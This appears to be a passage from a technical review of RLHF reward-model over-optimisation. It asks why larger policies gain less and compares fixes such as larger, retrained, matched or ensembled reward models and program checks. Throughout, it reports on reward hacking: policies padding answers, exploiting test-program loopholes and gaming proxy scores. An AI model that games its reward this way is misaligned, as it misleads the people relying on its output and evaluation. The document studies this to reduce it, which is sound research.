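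Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its standard deviation over all the initial policy's responses, so a gain of 0.1 may not be the same absolute improvement for two policies. The reward variance in the table is effectively the share of the total variance that lies among responses to the same prompt. A lower value means that a policy's scores depend more on the prompt and less on which response it gives.

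Policy size also mattered much less than earlier training. The 1B Llama Instruct policy gained 63% less gold reward than the other 1B Llama policy and had about half the reward variance. If policies of different sizes also differ in how thoroughly they were tuned beforehand, experimenters could easily attribute the effect of that tuning to size.

Slow learning cannot explain Gao and colleagues' clearest result, that their larger policy gained less under best-of-n. Best-of-n involves no training and depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. The larger policy also gained less at the peak of the PPO runs, whereas slow learning should only have delayed the peak. Slow learning is also a doubtful explanation for Hou and colleagues' results, because they rescaled the rewards for each prompt, which keeps the training signal strong even when responses score nearly alike.

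Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, describe another way for training to stall. They prove that a policy can spend an arbitrarily long time concentrating on mediocre responses if these start out more probable than the best ones. Suppose a policy gives an acceptable response with a reward of 0.6 half the time and an excellent one with a reward of 1 in 1% of cases, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is 0.31. In a simple model with one parameter per response, each parameter grows in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage over the average:

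acceptable: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.31) = 0.145

excellent: 0.01 × (1 − 0.31) = 0.007

The acceptable response therefore gains strength about 21 times as fast. A reward model that wrongly gave it a low score would help, because the policy would move away from that response sooner. Shang and colleagues also show that errors on responses the policy hardly ever gives have almost no effect, so the same reward model can harm some policies more than others.

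A larger policy that usually gives acceptable answers might be more prone to this kind of stalling, but this is speculation because Shang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover policy size. A larger policy may also start with a higher probability of excellent answers.

### RLHF as an update of the initial policy

Gao and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why their larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. It builds on *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which interprets the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π_init · exp(r/β) / Z, as a Bayesian posterior. The initial policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) acts as the evidence. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would give only the highest-scoring response, which Korbak and colleagues consider undesirable even if the reward is perfect.

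Gao and colleagues suggest that, on this view, a larger policy may be a more accurate model of the people who wrote the demonstrations. It would have a better prior but no stronger evidence, so it would have no particular tendency to exploit the reward model sooner.

The Bayesian view also shows how a better prior can lead to a smaller gain. Suppose a small policy gives flawed answers 40% of the time and a large one 20% of the time, and the reward model scores good answers 2 points higher. With β = 1, the update multiplies the odds of a good answer by 7.4 for both policies. Flawed answers fall to 8% for the small policy and 3% for the large one, improvements of 32 and 17 percentage points. The large policy also moves less far, with a KL distance of 0.12 nats compared with 0.26 for the small one. The reward model is equally accurate for both, but the large policy has less headroom because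 it starts with fewer flawed answers.

The hypothesis makes one prediction of its own, that gains from RLHF should level off at some positive value as policies grow, because the policies should all approach the distribution of the demonstrations. The gains Hou and colleagues measured were still falling between 9B and 200B, which shows no sign of levelling off but doesn't rule it out. A better test would be whether an initial policy's loss on held-out demonstrations predicts its gain better than its size does.

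The theory may also not apply to these experiments. Korbak and colleagues' result concerns training with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out when they compared policy sizes, because they had found that it acted like early stopping. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result carries over to early stopping, but adds that such limiting results are in any case only suggestive of what happens in practice.

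The Bayesian view does not by itself explain why gold reward peaked at the same KL distance for both policies. That distance depends on how the reward model's errors relate to quality among each policy's responses. If this relationship differs between the two priors, gold reward can peak at different distances.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account did not explain why Bai and colleagues found reward growing roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. Normally distributed rewards could explain this, because the optimal policy's gain in proxy reward at KL distance K is then exactly s·√(2K), where s is now the spread of proxy reward. In this special case, policy size affects the gain in proxy reward at a given KL distance only through s.

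### Testing the explanations against the proxy-gold gap

Gao and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for larger and smaller policies. Since the larger policy gained less gold reward, this implies that it gained less proxy reward too, which counts against the explanation that it exploited the reward model more. A policy that had found more of the reward model's mistakes should have gained plenty of proxy reward and shown a wider gap.

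This argument depends on where the scores start. In Gao and colleagues' main plot of the PPO runs, the two policies start at different scores. They also provide a version in which every run starts at zero, and they do not specify which version they used to measure the gap between proxy and gold reward. Suppose they used the main plot, and the larger policy starts at 0.5 in gold reward but only 0.1 in proxy reward, because the small proxy misses most of its advantage. Its gap, proxy minus gold, then starts at −0.4. If the smaller policy's gap grows from 0 to 0.6 and the larger policy's gap also ends at 0.6, the larger policy's gap has grown by 1.0, so the larger policy has exploited the reward model more.

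The conclusion probably holds despite this objection. Gao and colleagues describe the gap as almost the same for the two sizes, without limiting this to the peak. If the two gap curves coincide from the start of training, the larger policy's gap also starts near zero, whichever scale Gao and colleagues used.

We can use a simple noise model to work out how each explanation should affect the gap. In this model, the proxy reward is true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed with variance 1 for the smaller policy. The table shows how the larger policy's results would differ at the same KL distance if one or both variances changed.

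| Change for the larger policy | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the variance in quality | −13% | −42% | +15% |
| Twice the variance in error | +22% | −18% | +63% |
| Half the variance in both | −29% | −29% | −29% |

Larger errors in the reward model would widen the gap considerably and raise the proxy gain, but Gao and colleagues did not find this. Their result fits best between the first and last rows, where the larger policy's responses differ much less in quality and perhaps a little less in error. We would expect this if the larger policy gives fewer poor answers. The model used here leaves out the eventual decline in gold reward, so it can't explain the equal peak distance.

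In Razin and colleagues' Pythia pair, by contrast, the larger policy gained more proxy reward but less gold reward, even though the reward models ranked its initial responses more accurately. The reason a larger policy gains less may therefore vary across policies and reward models.

A direct test would be to run best-of-n on policies of several sizes and select by gold reward instead of proxy reward. This would remove the reward model's errors and any difference in learning speed. If the larger policies still gained less at the same n, it would have to be because their responses differ less in quality.

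## Enlarging, retraining or replacing the reward model

If a fixed reward model limits what RLHF can achieve, a better one should raise true quality. It should also help larger policies more than smaller ones if the fixed reward model is the reason larger policies gain less. There is little evidence on this second prediction, because most researchers who change the reward model train only one size of policy.

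### Larger reward models

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on how Nvidia trains reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7B policy with each of four reward models. They built the reward models from the Qwen2.5 family, at 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

They tested the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests on which a language model judges the answers. The 72B reward model produced the best policy by the version of the score that adjusts for style, such as length and formatting. With the 7B reward model, the score depended heavily on whether this adjustment was applied. During training with the 7B model, reward rose as the answers got longer, apparently because the policy had learned to pad them. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

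The 72B reward model also led to a score about 3 points higher than the 7B one did on AIME25, a mathematics exam for strong school students. The exam has only 30 problems, so 3 points is about one problem. Coding scores differed by at most 1 point.

Training against the 7B reward model tended to collapse early. Wang and colleagues tried to delay this with a KL penalty, a different way of averaging the loss, and a transformation that keeps rewards between −1 and 1. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run.

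| Techniques used with the 7B reward model | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, new averaging | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, new averaging, bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Bounding the rewards allowed 400 more training steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2 points, but the style-adjusted score and the AIME25 score both fell. The extra training seems to have improved style more than substance. With the 72B reward model and a newer 8B policy, dropping all of these techniques, including the KL penalty, kept training stable and gave slightly better results.

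A larger reward model therefore helped this policy. Elsewhere, larger policies still gained less when Gao and colleagues switched to a 3B proxy and when Hou and colleagues used a 32B reward model. But when the Nvidia team trained an 8B and a 14B policy with the same 72B reward model, the larger policy lost little.

| Benchmark | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 71.7 → 89.9 (+18.2) | 73.9 → 93.1 (+19.2) |
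| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.3 → 67.3 (+3.0) | 68.3 → 71.3 (+3.0) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 → 67.3 (+10.6) | 63.1 → 72.3 (+9.2) |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 71.6 → 75.1 (+3.5) | 81.1 → 81.8 (+0.7) |

Of these benchmarks, ArenaHard is the closest to what the reward model scores, and the 14B policy gained about as much on it as the 8B one. On programming, RLHF removed about a quarter of each policy's errors, so their different starting scores account for the difference in points gained. The larger policy did clearly worse only on AIME25, a mathematics benchmark, and the RLHF prompts contained no mathematics. These results only mildly support the idea that a good enough reward model restores the larger policy's gain, because the two policies are close in size and nobody repeated the comparison with a weak reward model.

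### Reward models that match the policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of comparisons. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder benchmark of this kind and checked whether it predicts how useful a reward model is. They used each of 17 reward models separately to train the same 8B policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 answers from that policy.

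Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. In the table, "matched" reward models came from the same line of Tulu models as the policy, and the comparisons used to train them included prompts like those used in PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
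| Matched (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, other prompts only (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among the policy's answers, but PPO against them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the matched reward models. The mismatch was not very large, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training.

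Among the matched reward models, one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark worked as well as one that scored 68.7. Accuracy still mattered at low scores. Three more Tulu-based reward models scored between 6.1 and 42.0 on the benchmark, and the policies trained on them ended with scores between 38.0 and 56.4.

The results for the two reward models trained on other prompts are less clear. They lagged in PPO, but they were not especially good at best-of-16 either, so they may simply have been worse on these tasks.

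One explanation for the Llama result is that PPO, unlike best-of-n, moves the policy towards new responses, where an unmatched reward model may be less reliable. But Malik and colleagues did not plot gold reward against KL, so they cannot rule out that the policies learned slowly because the scores differed too little. The gap persisted when they reduced the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325, but this is only weak evidence against slow learning because the reduction was small.

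In experiments on policy size, replacing a small policy with a larger one also weakens the match with the reward model if that model started from the small policy or learned from its answers. The weaker match could account for some of the larger policy's smaller gain, but this is untested, since RewardBench 2 used a single policy for PPO. The Nvidia results show that a perfect match is unnecessary, because a reward model built on Qwen2.5 worked well for policies built on Qwen3. The two papers agree more closely on prompts. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

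### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Even a well-matched reward model becomes less suitable as the policy changes. In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and optimise the policy again.

Gao and colleagues used their RL equation, R = d(a − b·log d), to predict how much this should help. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k. Each round then adds

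(d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k))

and since log(d/k) = log d − log k, all k rounds together add

d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

A single round over the whole distance gives d(a − b·log d), so retraining adds b·d·log k to gold reward.

The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add, so k rounds of length d/k end at distance d from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on the steady growth of d in their PPO runs.

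Retraining doesn't change a in this formula, so it doesn't help with whatever part of the reward model's error a captures. If b is zero, as for normally distributed noise, retraining would have no benefit. If b is positive, the formula predicts a large benefit. After k rounds, the peak is k times as far out and k times as high, because each round repeats the first. With the invented constants a = 0.36 and b = 0.12, one round peaks at a gold reward of 0.89 and four rounds would reach 3.5.

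Under the formula, gold reward at a fixed d grows without limit as k increases, but KL distance sets a ceiling on that reward regardless of how often the reward model is retrained. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction must fail beyond some number of rounds, because their equation fails at small distances.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, is the closest test. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410M Pythia policy, reward models of 70M and 160M parameters, and a 7B gold reward model. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold reward collapsed and became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL, provided each round restarted from the initial policy.

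The best method pooled the comparisons from every round, which also quadrupled the amount of data, and more data would have helped anyway. But retraining on only the latest comparisons, or on a sample of constant size, also prevented the collapse, so the origin of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. This is good evidence for the extremal explanation of the decline, that reward models fail on responses unlike their training data.

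The gains flattened after about three rounds, although the formula predicts equal gains from every round. A little over-optimisation remained after four rounds. However, this version of the experiment restarted from the initial policy each round, so the distances don't add together as Gao and colleagues assume.

Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula describes, but this did much worse. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. This is partly because each round ran for 6,000 PPO steps, well past the peak, whereas the formula assumes that splitting the distance makes every round shorter. A fairer test would stop each round near its peak before retraining the reward model.

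The failure also suggests why a and b may not stay constant. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become less varied. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves little to select from, however good the new reward model is. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy. Results improved steadily, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

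### Updating the reward model during training

Full retraining takes a lot of compute, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, a method that updates only a small part of the reward model after every policy update. R2M feeds the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a response, into the reward model. An added attention layer extracts information from these states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response. The weight on the policy's states grows over training. R2M trains only this layer and the reward model's final scoring layer.

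R2M needs no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains on that pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Another loss term spreads out the scores of responses to the same prompt.

Huang and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen2.5 policy and an 8B Llama 3 policy, and compared their answers with fixed reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges. The next table shows how many times RL multiplied each policy's odds of winning, calculated from length-adjusted win rates.

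| Policy and algorithm | Frozen reward model | R2M |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, RLOO | 1.53 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, RLOO | 1.34 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRPO | 1.41 | 1.86 |

With a frozen reward model, the 8B policy gained less than the 3B one. With R2M the difference almost disappeared, as one would expect if the frozen reward model had been limiting the larger policy's gains. But the policies come from different families, and the reward model was built on Llama 3.1, so the Llama policy's hidden states may have been easier for R2M to use. Comparing policies within one family would be an easy way to settle this.

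It is also unclear where the improvement comes from. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy, even though it had trained on its own rankings. If the reward model badly overrates a response, R2M labels that response as preferred, which should reinforce the mistake. Huang and colleagues argue that the hidden states add information about human preferences, and replacing them with random noise did remove the benefit.

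Part of R2M's benefit came from spreading out the reward model's scores, which has little to do with accuracy. For the Llama policy with RLOO, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Training with only the term that spreads out the scores raised it to 31.5%, about half of the improvement. This is plausibly because a policy learns faster when its responses' scores differ more, as Razin and colleagues' theory predicts.

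Updating a reward model can also make the policy worse. On summaries of Reddit posts, RLOO with the frozen reward model won 75.3% of comparisons, and R2M raised this to 81.6%. Training the reward model further before RL lowered the win rate to 67.3%, and updating only its scoring layer during RL lowered it to 66.9%.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

A developer can combine several reward models instead of improving one. The simplest way is to average their scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so a response must score well on every reward model. A third approach lowers the reward when the scores differ, treating the spread as a sign of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues proposed combining ensembles with conservative optimisation of this kind. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), also penalised uncertain responses and concluded that ensembles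 "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Averaging can't remove an error that all the reward models make. Suppose each score is true quality plus a shared error plus an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed. If quality has variance 1 and the two errors have variance 0.5 each, the correlation between the average score of m models and true quality is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + 0.5 + 0.5/m)

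One reward model gives ρ = 0.71, five give 0.79, and infinitely many give 0.82. The attainable gain in gold reward at a given KL distance is proportional to ρ, so using five models instead of one would increase the gain by 12%, and adding more could increase it by only about another 3%. If the models' errors were entirely separate, using five would increase the gain by 29%.

Worst-case optimisation and penalties for disagreement catch a response that one reward model overrates, but not one that all the models overrate. If every model learned from the same annotators that long answers are better, they will all score a padded answer too highly.

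Later results are consistent with this. When Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds, the policy did no better than with the latest reward model alone. Averaging the models' parameters, which avoids running several models at once, performed about the same. These reward models were trained on responses from different policies, so their errors should have overlapped less than those of models trained on identical data.

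Ensembles worked better when the individual reward models were larger. Moving from 70M to 160M parameters helped averaging and worst-case optimisation more than it helped any other method, and by the fourth round both performed nearly as well as pooling all the data. Both sizes are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether ensembles of modern reward models would improve in the same way.

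### Replacing the reward model with a check

For mathematics and programming, a developer can drop the learned reward model and have a program check the answer. Tan and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5 policies of seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, using GRPO and over 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the share of held-out problems a policy got wrong, L, followed

log L = −k(N)·log D + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

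where D is the amount of training data, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level. For base models, one of their fits gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion. The table shows what this implies.

| Policy size | k(N) | Errors removed by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.006 | 1% |
| 7B | 0.051 | 11% |
| 32B | 0.099 | 20% |
| 72B | 0.116 | 24% |

Larger policies therefore removed a larger share of their errors, the opposite of what Hou and colleagues found. The advantage grew slowly beyond 32B. Llama 3 policies from 1B to 70B followed an equation of the same form.

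An alternative equation in the paper's appendix includes a separate upper limit on how much training could improve each policy. Fitted to the first 30% of training, the equation estimates this limit at 7 percentage points for the 3B policy, 19 for 7B, 25 for 14B, 33 for 32B and 31 for 72B. These limits are extrapolated, not measured gains, and Tan and colleagues treat the equation as tentative.

The difficulty of the problems, and not only the reliability of the rewards, may explain much of the result. After training, the 3B base policy still got 86% of the held-out problems wrong, so training probably had few correct answers to reinforce. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled study which found that RL with checkable answers works best on problems that the policy does not already solve but that are not impossible for it. Large policies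 therefore gain more than small ones from hard problems and less from easy ones. Separating the effects of difficulty and reward error would require training the same policies on the same problems, once with a learned reward model and once with a checker.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several kinds of reward at ByteDance. Performance on tasks scored by an ordinary reward model improved until about step 2,100 and then got worse. On tasks scored by a generative reward model that could see a correct answer, it improved until about step 2,800. On tasks checked by programs, it improved throughout. More reliable rewards seem to postpone or prevent the decline, much as a stronger grader did for Mahmoud and colleagues. But the tasks also differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the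 delay came from the reward.

They also found that they could get more from an imperfect reward model by using it only where it is hard to exploit. Adding five million prompts to an original one million had brought no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's answers above reference answers that should have been hard to beat, and manual inspection showed that many of those answers were exploits. The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and trained on programming and mathematics first. This beat ordinary PPO by 1.1 points for both a 25B and a 150B policy on one test set, and by 1.2 and 1.4 points on a harder one. The gain from these changes was no smaller for the larger policy, though it is not the whole gain from RLHF.

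*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) gives a general reason to expect checks to suit larger policies: a program that runs code or validates a proof stays just as reliable as answers become more sophisticated. This holds for a complete check, but the test program in Beigi and colleagues' experiment had loopholes, and their larger policies exploited them more.

A strict rule-based reward can also be worse than a learned one. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), policies trained with a rule-based reward became unstable and eventually deteriorated, both on mathematics and on questions from many subjects, while policies trained with a learned reward model kept improving. A likely reason is that simple rules reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and such answers are more common outside mathematics.

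In some newer methods, the reward improves along with the policy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards answers through pairwise comparisons based on written criteria, on the theory that models check answers better than they write them and that this advantage grows with size. The trained policy beat its starting version 54.6% of the time at 0.6B and 75.2% at 14B. In Bradley-Terry terms, the improvement at 14B was about six times as large. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found a similar trend on reasoning tasks. When it counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, gains were most pronounced at 4B and 8B, while results at 0.6B and 1.7B were mixed. The paper attributes this to larger models filtering out errors more accurately. Both results are consistent with reward quality limiting what larger policies gain, but neither isolates the effect of reward quality,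 because the policy and the source of its reward grew together.

Researchers have directly tested only larger reward models and checkable rewards on several policy sizes within one model family, and neither set of results settles the question. The evidence for each of the other methods, iterated retraining, ensembles and matching, comes mainly from experiments with a single policy size. The missing experiment would be to train a small and a large policy from one family against both a weak and a strong reward model, and compare how much each policy gains from the stronger reward model.
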